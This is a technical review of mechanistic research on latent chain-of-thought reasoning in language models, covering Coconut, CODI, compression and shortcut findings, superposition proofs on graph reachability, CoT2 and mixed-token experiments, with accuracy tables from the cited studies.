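# Compression, shortcuts and superposition in latent chain-of-thought reasoning: the mechanistic evidence

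## How latent chain-of-thought works and what the three claims mean

In latent chain-of-thought, a language model works through a problem in vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the model, before it writes an answer. It is an alternative to explicit chain-of-thought, in which the model writes its intermediate reasoning as text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons for trying vectors. First, most tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes) in a written solution only keep the prose fluent, yet each takes nearly as much computation as the few that carry the reasoning. Second, writing a step down commits the model to that step, whereas a vector might represent several alternatives at once.

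The drawback of latent reasoning is that people cannot read the vectors. They can read a written chain of thought and check it for mistakes or signs of harmful behaviour, even though it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers have therefore examined the internals of latent reasoning models and reported that latent thoughts compress several reasoning steps into fewer, that answers often reach the output by a shortcut, and that one vector can hold several candidate lines of reasoning in superposition. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) list all three as findings of earlier work and argue that they leave open how the reasoning develops from step to step. Each of the three terms has more than one meaning in this literature, and a result that supports a claim in one sense may be irrelevant to another.

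### From written steps to latent thoughts

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each input token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, and attention lets each update use information from earlier positions. The top layer's output at the last position is the last hidden state, h. To generate text, the model multiplies h by an output matrix W, converts the result into token probabilities, softmax(Wh), and picks one token. The embedding of that token becomes the next input.

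Explicit chain-of-thought repeats this cycle until the solution is complete. One pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, but each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a longer chain permits a longer sequence of dependent operations. Each token carries little information, however. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that most of these studies use, the hidden state has 768 numbers, while the written token conveys only which of about 50,000 vocabulary entries the model picked. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes explicit reasoning as a chain of collapses, in which the model reduces the hidden state at every intermediate step to a token and then re-reads that token as ordinary text.

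Latent chain-of-thought skips the collapse and feeds a vector back. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process as a recurrence, which in slightly simplified notation is:

hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the whole transformer, e₁ to eₜ are the vectors already fed back, and g is a function that prepares the hidden state for use as an input. Each hₜ is a latent thought. After a set number of rounds, the model goes back to generating text and writes its answer. At that point it can attend directly to the question as well as to all the latent thoughts, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the thoughts.

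### How Coconut and CODI learn to do it

Hao and colleagues called their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". In Coconut, g is the identity, so the last hidden state goes back in unchanged. Training uses solved problems and removes the written solution a piece at a time. For example, GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 school arithmetic problems whose steps are bare equations, includes this problem: of 600 employees, 30% get a promotion and 10% get a bonus; how many get neither? The solution has four steps: 600 × 30 / 100 = 180, then 600 × 10 / 100 = 60, then 180 + 60 = 240, then 600 − 240 = 360.

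At first the model learns to write all four equations. In the next stage, two latent thoughts replace the first equation, and the model must write the other three and the answer. Two stages later, six latent thoughts replace the first three equations. The final stage keeps the six thoughts and removes the fourth equation, so the model must get from the question to the answer, 360, without writing any steps. For logic problems, Hao and colleagues used one thought per step and six stages.

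The training loss covers only the text that remains after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains a thought to help predict what comes next, not to encode the sentence it replaced. GPT-2 trained on the gradual schedule solved 34.1% of the arithmetic test problems. When training began directly with six thoughts and no written steps, it solved 14.4%, no better than the 16.5% solved by a model that answers at once.

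Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model plays two roles. As teacher it writes out the solution and then the answer. As student it sees the question, runs through its latent thoughts and answers. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_align

The first two terms reward correct text in each role. The third measures the difference between the two hidden states at every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:", and it adjusts only the student. Shen and colleagues chose that position because earlier work had found much information about the answer there. Using a simplified form of attention without the softmax, they also derive that a written solution adds a shift to the hidden state at the colon, and that the student can learn to reproduce this shift. Because of the simplification,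 the derivation is more a motivation for the design than a proof that it works. In CODI, the function g is a small learned two-layer network followed by a normalisation step.

Shen and colleagues also tested the parts separately on GPT-2. Full CODI solved 43.7% of the problems. Removing the alignment term cut that to 24.5%, while removing the small network g cut it only to 42.5%. They had to delete the last equation from the teacher's solution, because otherwise the teacher could copy that equation's result to the colon, and the hidden state there would carry little of the reasoning. Leaving the equation in reduced accuracy to 31.7%.

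Neither Coconut nor CODI specifies what an individual latent thought should contain. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this weak supervision and contrast it with methods such as SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder during training that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent thought. Since Coconut and CODI have no such requirement, researchers can only find out what each thought contains by inspecting the trained model.

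Both methods normally run a fixed number of thoughts, whatever the problem. Hao and colleagues tried a classifier that decides when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed number, so they kept the fixed number for simplicity. That number is usually six, which comes from using two thoughts for each of three equations in arithmetic and one thought for each of at most six steps in the logic tasks. Shen and colleagues adopted six to match Coconut, and found that accuracy on arithmetic peaked there for both methods. They suggest that fewer thoughts cannot express the steps, while more make training harder without helping, since most problems have no further steps. A one-step problem still gets six thoughts, so there is no prior reason to expect the third thought to hold the third step.

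### The test problems

The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K-Aug. The two logic datasets use invented nouns, so a model cannot answer from general knowledge. In one ProntoQA problem, the model must decide whether "Stella is not floral" is true, given facts such as "Stella is a zumpus" and "Zumpuses are gorpuses" mixed with many irrelevant ones. The relevant chain runs from zumpus through gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus to floral, so the statement is false.

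Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more search. One of its problems asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, so Tom is a lempus. But Tom is also a dumpus, and every terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus, and nothing at the start shows which branch is right. The facts in each problem form a directed graph, which on average has 23 nodes, 36 edges and a shortest path of 3.8 edges. A path leads from the entity to only one of the two categories offered. Hao and colleagues also balanced the sizes of the two families of nodes so that a model could not pick the answer by counting. Guessing still scores 50%, and a model can name the right category without finding the path.

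Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ran both methods on all three datasets with two base models, next to a model that writes its reasoning and one that answers at once. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Base model and method | GSM8K-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, immediate answer | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2 small, written steps | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
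| GPT-2 small, Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 small, CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, immediate answer | 30.1 | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, written steps | 59.4 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 35.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 56.0 | 93.6 | 99.0 |

On arithmetic, the latent methods are more accurate than answering immediately but, with one narrow exception, less accurate than written steps. On ProsQA, they beat written steps with both base models, so the dataset became the main evidence cited for the idea that latent thoughts search in parallel. Accuracy alone cannot support that idea. The models that answer immediately never saw a worked solution in training, so they may do worse because of what they learned rather than because they lack latent thoughts.

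### What compression, shortcut and superposition can mean

In work on efficiency, compression is a ratio of lengths. CODI's six thoughts and two boundary markers replace about 25 written tokens, which Shen and colleagues report as 3.1-fold compression. The ratio rises to 7.8 when the training solutions use full sentences. This kind of compression is part of the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The model can still have more thoughts than the solution has steps, as in the problem about the employees, which has four equations and gets six thoughts.

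The mechanistic claim is that the model represents fewer intermediate results than the task has steps. Testing it requires a task whose intermediate results the experimenter knows. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used a chain of updates in which s₁ = x₁ and each later value is sₜ = sₜ₋₁·xₜ + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Each application of the rule is a hop. With two hops, the model must compute s₂ and then use it to get the answer, s₃. Intermediate values such as s₂ are called bridge states. If a model compresses a longer chain, some bridge states should not appear at any position or layer, which is what Liang and Pan report for chains of four hops or more. However, a value that seems absent may be present in a form that the detection method does not pick up.

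A shortcut is a route from question to answer that bypasses the steps the latent thoughts are supposed to compute. Liang and Pan use the word for a direct copy, in which attention moves the last number (x₃ in the two-hop case) from the question to the answer position without going through the latent thoughts. This shortcut is mild, because the final update needs x₃ anyway and only the last piece of arithmetic happens outside the thoughts.

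*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes a more drastic case on ProsQA, in which the model already has the answer when it finishes reading the question and carries it unchanged through the latent thoughts. If so, deleting the thoughts should not change the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses "shortcut" to mean that the model relies on a regularity of the dataset. It tests for this by skewing how often each multiple-choice option is correct, or by adding a passage that is related to the answer but does not state it, and checking whether the model follows the cue.

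A model can reach its answer early without relying on regularities in the data. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a model might carry out some form of search on ProsQA while it processes the question. It would then have reasoned without using the latent thoughts. Deleting the thoughts can therefore show that any reasoning happens elsewhere, but showing that the model never reasoned requires a test with altered data.

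Superposition has a weak sense and a strong one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. They call it forced when someone builds the input by mixing token embeddings, and learned when it emerges from training on a task that rewards parallel exploration. This definition requires only that probability be spread over candidates, so even a model undecided between two words in the middle of an ordinary sentence meets it.

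Parallel search requires the model to carry several candidates forward and develop each of them. In Tom's problem, a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time, would hold terpus and dumpus after one step. After two steps it would hold everything that follows from either of them, namely fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus. After three it would reach lempus, but also yerpus, which follows from fompus and does not help solve the problem. A model that gives terpus 60% and dumpus 40%, and then continues only along the path to lempus, has spread its probability without searching in parallel. Aswal and colleagues therefore require that competing incorrect candidates be present at the same time as the correct one. Cui and colleagues add that if the search is truly breadth-first, the number of possibilities should increase with each latent step, and a decline indicates that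 the model is discarding some of them.

Hao and colleagues claimed superposition in the strong sense for Coconut, and theoretical papers such as *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyse how it could arise when a simplified two-layer transformer learns to search a graph. Superposition differs from compression in that it concerns how many paths the model represents rather than how much of a single path. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly contrasts a method whose latent tokens encode several trajectories with others that compress one. Both claims can matter less if the model takes a shortcut, because a model that settled on its answer while reading the question may not use the candidates that a later thought appears to hold.

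### Instruments

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector, as if the model were about to write a word from it, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If 180 ranks near the top for a latent thought in the employee problem, the thought is in some way related to the first intermediate result. Hao and colleagues note that Coconut's thoughts are not meant to map back to words, though the lens can still be applied to them, so it may miss some of their content. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity, such as s₂, from an internal vector. It can find information in forms that the lens cannot detect, but it can also find information that the model never uses, since both methods show only correlation.

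Attention analysis measures how strongly one position draws on others. Cui and colleagues marked the ten tokens with the highest attention scores for each piece of an answer, to see whether they belonged to the question or were latent thoughts. A high score does not establish that the information passed along the connection changed the output, so this evidence is also correlational. Blocking the connection and checking whether the answer changes is a causal test, which Liang and Pan ran in addition to drawing attention maps.

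Activation patching compares three runs. The clean run uses the original question and the corrupted run uses an altered one, for instance with a different number. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter copies in one internal vector from the clean run. If the output moves back towards the clean answer, that vector carries information that affects the answer. Aswal and colleagues put this on a scale by measuring how far each output distribution lies from the clean one:

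effect = 1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching)

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, while a negative value means that the patch made things worse.

Ablation removes or destroys a vector to see whether the answer depends on it. The simplest way to ablate latent thoughts is to insert the end-of-latent marker early, so that the model must answer after fewer thoughts or none. Other researchers overwhelm the thoughts with noise or replace them with thoughts from a different question. Patching and ablation both show causal effects, but patching tests whether a thought can influence the answer, while ablation tests whether the model needs that thought. Aswal and colleagues observe that language models often contain several circuits for the same behaviour, so a thought can influence the answer even if the model could reach the same answer without it.

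To attribute a pattern to latent reasoning in particular, researchers need a matched control as well as these instruments. A matched control is a comparison model with the same training or format but without the mechanism in question. Hao and colleagues trained one on Coconut's schedule, replacing the hidden state that Coconut would feed back with a special pause token that is the same for every problem. A pattern that also appears in this model cannot be due to feeding back hidden states.

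### The models studied

Most of this evidence comes from small models. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion, and Liang and Pan's default model has only three layers. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both methods to Qwen3-4B, and Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Coconut. The largest model in these studies is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed it mixed token embeddings and did not train it to produce latent thoughts.

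The gain from Coconut also shrank in the larger models that Hao and colleagues tried. On arithmetic, it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They suspect that long training on text makes the switch to latent reasoning harder. None of these experiments used a commercial frontier model, so they cannot show whether any deployed system reasons in latent thoughts.

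## Proofs that one vector can carry many search paths

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut searches several branches of a problem at once. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer can do this with one vector per step. They specified weights for a two-layer transformer whose latent thoughts carry out a breadth-first search. The proof doesn't establish whether training finds such a solution, a question the same six researchers took up in *Emergence of Superposition*.

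### The reachability construction

The task is directed graph reachability, an abstract version of ProsQA. The model receives a list of directed edges, a root node and two candidate nodes, and must name the one candidate that the root can reach. Each node has its own token, and each edge is written as three tokens: its source, its target and a marker that closes the edge. The prompt lists the edges, then a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the root.

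The construction gives different tokens orthonormal embeddings, which means that each embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. A sum of such embeddings works like a list. Its dot product with a node's embedding is positive if the node is in the sum and zero if it isn't. Let V_c be the set of nodes that lie within c edges of the root, |V_c| the number of nodes in it, and u_v the embedding of node v. The latent thought after c steps is then

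t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c.

The factor in front keeps the length of the thought at 1. The starting point, t₀, is the embedding of the root, the last token of the prompt.

The first layer stores the edges. Every position has a space for its own content and two empty spaces, which Zhu and colleagues call buffers. At each edge marker, one attention head copies the source node, two positions back, into the first buffer, and another copies the target node, one position back, into the second. At all other positions, these heads attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing. They need only the standard positional encodings, the signals a transformer uses to tell positions apart, so the same weights work for every graph up to a maximum prompt length.

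The second layer expands the search. Its single head compares the current thought with the source node stored at each edge marker. The two match only if the thought already contains that source node, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the edges leaving the nodes reached so far. It then adds the target nodes of those edges to the thought.

The result contains traces of unrelated nodes, because softmax attention never falls to exactly zero. The nodes that belong in the thought also have unequal weights. The feed-forward part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, fixes both problems with a threshold. It reads the weight of every node, replaces weights above the threshold with 1 and all others with 0, and converts these new weights back into a vector. After normalisation, this vector is t_{c+1}.

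To get the answer, the experimenter appends an answer marker after the last thought. In the first layer, this marker copies the last thought. In the second, it attends to the reasoning marker, where the first layer has stored the two candidates, and adds them to the copy. The reachable candidate appears in both the thought and the candidate pair, so it gets a weight of 2. Every other entry gets at most 1, so the model outputs the reachable candidate.

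### One search, step by step

Suppose a graph has six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→E. The root is A and the candidates are E and F. The correct path is A→C→E, but nothing at the first step shows that C is a better choice than B.

| Vector | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t₁ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t₂ before the threshold | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.12 | about 0 |
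| t₂ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Output at the answer marker | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

At the first step the thought contains only A, so the head divides its attention between A→B and A→C and adds B and C to the thought. The threshold and normalisation then give A, B and C equal weights of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

At the second step, five edges leave the nodes in the thought. Each gets a fifth of the attention, including A→B and A→C, which lead to nodes the thought already contains. D receives twice as much weight as E because two of the five edges lead to it. The threshold removes this difference, so t₂ holds all five reachable nodes at 1/√5, or about 0.45. It doesn't include F because no edge leads there. A third thought would be identical to the second, so extra steps do no harm. At the answer marker, E has twice the weight of anything else.

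The model keeps B and D to the end even though neither is on a path to either candidate, which makes this parallel search in the strong sense.

### The theorem and the comparison with written chains

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum input length (including the thoughts and the answer marker), there is a two-layer transformer with an output matrix whose same weights work for every directed graph with at most n_max nodes, where n_max is smaller than the vocabulary size. Given any root and any two candidates, exactly one of which is reachable from the root, the model outputs the reachable candidate after any number of thoughts greater than the graph's diameter, D, which is the longest distance in edges between two nodes that a path connects. The vectors need a width proportional to the vocabulary size.

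Zhu and colleagues summarise this as D steps and compare it with written chains, for which the best known result for transformers of fixed depth takes O(n²) steps on a graph with n nodes, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than the square of n. This result, from earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, is an upper bound. It shows that a written chain of this length is enough, but nobody has shown that a shorter one would fail. Zhu and colleagues say that this is unclear and list a lower bound as future work, so the theorem does not prove that latent thoughts need fewer steps than text. A written chain can also keep track of several branches by naming their nodes one after another, but it is not known how many tokens that takes.

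A transformer may also not need either kind of chain. As Zhu and colleagues note, Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can solve reachability without a chain if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. A 12-layer model might therefore do much of the search on graphs as small as those in ProsQA while it reads the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggested, and the theorem does not exclude this.

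The required width also makes the result less surprising, because with at least one dimension per token, a thought can have a separate on-or-off entry for each node. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabularies. Zhu and colleagues point out that the content and buffer spaces could overlap in a smaller space if their vectors were nearly orthogonal, but the theorem assumes exact orthogonality. It also uses a hard threshold, whereas trained transformers use smooth functions.

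### What a trained two-layer model does

To see whether training leads to anything like the construction, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model with 8 attention heads and 768 dimensions from random weights. They used 14,785 ProsQA problems with three- or four-hop solutions for training and 419 more for testing. They rewrote the problems in the construction's format, with a dedicated token for each node. Following Coconut's stages, they trained the model to predict the i-th node of the given solution after i latent thoughts, and never used the other branches as targets.

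Coconut reached almost perfect accuracy. Models of the same size solved about 75% of the problems, whether they wrote out their steps or answered immediately. Guessing would give 50%. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps reached 83%.

The first layer matched the construction closely. In a representative example, each edge marker put nearly all its attention on the source and target of its own edge. In the second layer, attention favoured edges that start at reachable nodes. At the first step, these edges scored 2.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for edges that start elsewhere. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, with standard deviations larger than either, but edges on the correct path still scored 2.23.

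Zhu and colleagues also took the dot product of each thought with each node's embedding. In the construction, this dot product is the node's weight. The table gives the mean over three training runs with different random seeds. After a given number of steps, the frontier consists of the nodes exactly that many edges from the root. The groups are nested, so the node on the correct path also counts towards the averages for frontier and reachable nodes.

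| Nodes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Reachable | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Frontier | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| On the correct path | 6.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.3 |

In the construction, the last three rows would be equal at every step. In the trained model, the values for nodes from earlier steps shrink, and the value for the node on the correct path grows relative to the rest. That value is about 1.3 times the frontier average at the first step and more than 4 times at the fourth, even though it raises the average itself. The thoughts therefore look like a broad search at first and like a strong preference for one path by the end. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a prioritised search.

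The preference may arise because the training targets always came from the correct path. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained a variant whose target at each stage was a random node from the frontier. The variant also reached almost perfect accuracy, and its dot products had a similar distribution. Zhu and colleagues did not explain why it still gave extra weight to the correct path when the intermediate targets did not single that path out.

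These measurements are all correlational. They show which nodes a thought resembles and where attention goes, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether removing a wrong branch from a thought, or swapping one thought for another, changes the answer. Coconut is much more accurate than a model that answers immediately, which suggests that the small Coconut model depends on its thoughts, although the two models also differ in their training.

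### How training could produce superposition

The trained model put weight on several branches even though it was trained on only one solution per problem. *Emergence of Superposition* offers an explanation based on a mathematical analysis of training in a simplified version of the two-layer model. The analysis covers two stages of training. In the thought-generation stage, the model learns to expand the search by one step, and in the prediction stage, it learns to turn the last thought into an answer.

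The analysis makes substantial simplifications. It starts with a first layer that already copies edges as in the construction, and a second layer that has only attention, with no softmax or feed-forward block. It treats one expansion at a time and assumes that earlier training has produced an evenly weighted thought. The training data for each expansion are a single graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way, so the model cannot learn to treat a node differently because of its name. As a result, one number, μ, describes everything the second layer learns in this stage.

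This number is the index-matching logit. A logit is a score before a softmax turns it into a probability or a share of attention, and μ measures how strongly a thought attends to an edge whose source node it contains. If λ_v is the weight of node v in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

β_v = λ_v + μ · (sum of λ_u over all nodes u in the thought with an edge u→v).

When μ is zero, the thought never expands. Any positive μ gives some weight to every node one step further on. The model then uses these weights as scores to predict the next node of the given solution. *Emergence of Superposition* derives that μ changes during training at a rate proportional to

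d* − F(μ).

Here d* is the number of edges from the thought's nodes to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each node. It rises with μ because a larger μ shifts probability towards nodes with many incoming edges.

In the second step of the six-node example, the thought holds A, B and C. The correct next node, E, has one incoming edge, while D has two. As μ grows from zero, the model learns to follow edges, which helps it predict E but also shifts probability towards D. Beyond a μ of about 0.89, found by solving F(μ) = 1 for this graph, the shift hurts more than following edges helps. At that value, the model gives E a probability of 13% and D 21%, with most of the rest on the nodes it had already reached. If μ were 10, the search would almost lose the correct branch, with D at about 99% and E at only 0.3%.

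The theorem generalises the example by showing that μ settles at a finite value if some node has more incoming edges than the correct one, and grows without limit if the correct node has the most or ties for the most. The first expansion always produces a tie, because each neighbour of the root has exactly one edge from it. Unlimited growth is harmless there because the neighbours get equal weight at any μ. The theorem also covers a different training target that rewards probability on any reachable node. That target does not penalise the model for favouring D, so μ grows without limit on every graph.

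The argument thus depends on the fact that the number of incoming edges doesn't identify the right branch. Training on single solutions therefore discourages the model from relying too much on that number, and several branches keep comparable weight. The argument also depends on the softmax, because in the simplified model's thought D has exactly twice the weight of E for any value of μ, and the difference becomes extreme only when a softmax exponentiates the scores.

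In the prediction stage, each node's score is its weight in the last thought times a factor μ_A, plus a bonus μ_R if it is one of the two candidates. The bonus must be large enough to raise the reachable candidate's score above those of nodes like D that have more weight in the thought but are not candidates. *Emergence of Superposition* proves that training increases μ_A and μ_R in a ratio that achieves this, and that the probability of the right answer approaches 1. The result also holds for new graphs if no other node outweighs the reachable candidate by more than in training.

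### What the logit measurements showed

The researchers then trained a full two-layer model on the same ProsQA problems, this time shuffling the node labels, and it solved 96.2% of the test problems. As a proxy for μ, they measured how much higher the attention logits were for edges leaving the frontier than for all other edges. In the first stage of training, this difference rose steadily and levelled off at around 60 after about 125 epochs (passes through the training data). In the second stage, the model learned to favor edges leaving the frontier at its second thought in far fewer epochs. It also favored them at the third and fourth thoughts before it had trained with more than two, which suggests that it had learned a reusable expansion step.

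The difference grew much faster with a target that rewarded every node on the new frontier, and it showed no sign of levelling off after 150 epochs, as the theorem predicts. But the model trained on that target solved 99.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the one with the bounded logit. A bounded logit may explain why training on single solutions preserves several branches, but the comparison gives no evidence that a model needs a bounded logit to search well. In the prediction stage, the measured counterparts of μ_A and μ_R rose together as predicted but levelled off after about five epochs, whereas in the theory they grow forever. The researchers suggest that the thoughts keep changing during this stage, which the theory does not allow for.

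Whether training succeeds also depends on its settings. In a separate comparison, the standard two-layer model solved 98.8% of the problems. Accuracy fell to 62.0% with half the width (384), 58.1% with double the learning rate, and 67.4% with 12 layers. With a lower learning rate and a longer first stage, the 12-layer model reached 99.6%. The simplified analysis explains little about such failures because it starts with the first layer already in place.

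### How much room parallel paths need

The reachability proof assumes a dimension for every token, so it doesn't show how many paths fit into a narrower vector. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) studies this question with a method called CoT2. Unlike Coconut, CoT2 feeds back an average of all the token embeddings at each step, weighted by the probabilities the model computes for the tokens. CoT2 also trains the model directly to use superposition. Its training targets spread probability over the states that several solution attempts visit, whereas Coconut's targets come from one solution.

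The main task Gozeten and colleagues study is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For the numbers 2, 1 and 4, the running total after the first number is 2 or −2. After the second it is 3, 1, −1 or −3. The best final total is 1, from −2 − 1 + 4. There are 2^m ways to choose the signs for m numbers, and a model that commits to a sign too early may miss the best total. Gozeten and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can solve this task with CoT2 by tracking all running totals in parallel, if the embedding dimension is large enough.

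Their experiments show the effect of that condition. They trained two-layer models on lists of four digits, which allow 16 sign choices, and varied both the embedding dimension and the number of paths in the training targets. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Paths in the training targets | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
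| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

With 16 dimensions, accuracy is best at 8 paths, and tracking all 16 works no better than following one. With 24 dimensions, the model benefits from tracking all 16. With 32 dimensions, four paths are already enough. The best number of paths therefore depends on the vector's width, and tracking too many can reduce accuracy.

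Gozeten and colleagues also analyse a version of CoT2 that samples K tokens at each step and averages their embeddings. They prove that, under suitable conditions, it is as powerful as the familiar technique of writing K chains and combining their answers. On the sign task with 32 dimensions, CoT2 solved 98.9% of problems, Coconut 92.6% and written steps 84.9%. On ProsQA, with a structured input instead of sentences, the figures were 93.4%, 90.0% and 68.5%. CoT2's advantage over Coconut is evidence that explicit targets help when a search algorithm can supply them. Because CoT2 receives the alternatives during training, the results don't show that models develop superposition on their own.

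### Pretrained models and other tasks

These proofs do not imply that a pretrained language model would learn the same solution. The experiments that support them used small models trained from random weights, which received the graph in a fixed format with one token per node. A pretrained GPT-2 starts with embeddings that are not orthonormal, splits an invented noun such as "terpus" into several tokens, and already has tendencies learned from predicting ordinary text. Later experiments test this directly by comparing models trained from scratch with fine-tuned ones.

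Reachability and the sign task are also special because both have many possible states at each step, simple rules for moving between them, and no early indication of which branch is right. The arithmetic problem about the 600 employees has no such uncertainty once the model has parsed the question. Since 30% of 600 is 180, holding 170 alongside it would not help. The proofs give no reason to expect superposition on problems like this.

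In other theoretical work, the benefit also depends on the task. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) finds that written chains have the advantage of allowing approximate counting and sampling, because a model picks their tokens at random according to its probabilities. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats reasoning as a route through a graph of decisions and measures exploration by how evenly a model spreads probability over the next steps. It proves that latent chains explore more broadly than written chains but are worse at executing a procedure. The result for written chains assumes that successful ones put high probability on a single next step, so their lack of exploration follows largely from that assumption.

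## When superposition appears: training from scratch, fine-tuning and mixed tokens

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether models use superposition in practice in three settings: pretrained models that receive mixtures of token embeddings, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small models trained with Coconut from scratch. They found signs of superposition only in the models trained from scratch. The models also differ in depth, vocabulary and task format, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the result.

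### Mixed tokens in pretrained models

Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, lets a pretrained model reason in vectors without any further training. Like CoT2, it feeds back a probability-weighted average of the token embeddings:

ẽ = Σ pₖ · eₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of token k and eₖ is its embedding. If the model gives "so" 60% and "then" 40%, the next input lies between the embeddings of the two words, a little closer to "so". Each mixture replaces one written token, so the method isn't designed to shorten the reasoning.

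If a model kept both options open, its layers should show more uncertainty than they do for ordinary tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this mainly on the 64-layer QwQ-32B while it solved competition maths problems. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five layers and measured the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Entropy was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last one. It followed almost the same pattern when the model reasoned in ordinary tokens. However, the model generated the two chains separately, so their content may have differed.

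In a second test, they replaced one mixture at a time with the embedding of its most likely token, left all earlier mixtures in place, and compared the model's hidden states with and without the replacement. The hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was at most about 0.1 and fell to around 0.0001 in the middle layers.

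This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inputs were barely mixed. The weights in QwQ-32B's mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms). Two tokens weighted roughly 95.5% and 4.5% give that entropy, while two equally weighted tokens give 0.69. Replacing such a mixture with its main token hardly changes the input, so the hidden states would stay similar even in a model that could follow two paths.

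The mixtures also rarely combined different ideas about how to solve the problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that they usually combined alternative prepositions, punctuation marks or formatting characters, such as "(" and "{".

To mix the tokens more evenly, they gave equal weight to the 3, 10 or 15 most likely ones. By the middle layers, the states had still moved close to those for the most likely token alone. Because the weights were equal, the preference for that token presumably came from the surrounding text. The other tokens did have some effect. With three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B solved 94.0% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark and took 5,388 steps on average, compared with 97.1% and 4,326 steps when it wrote its reasoning in ordinary tokens.

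### Two continuations in one pass

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, made a more informative comparison. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B's solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). At each step they ran the model three times, once with the mixture, once with its most likely token and once with its second most likely token. The mixture almost always led to the same prediction as the most likely token, and its prediction often differed nearly as much as possible from the one the second token produced. The model therefore responds to which token it receives, but most of these mixtures were probably also dominated by one token.

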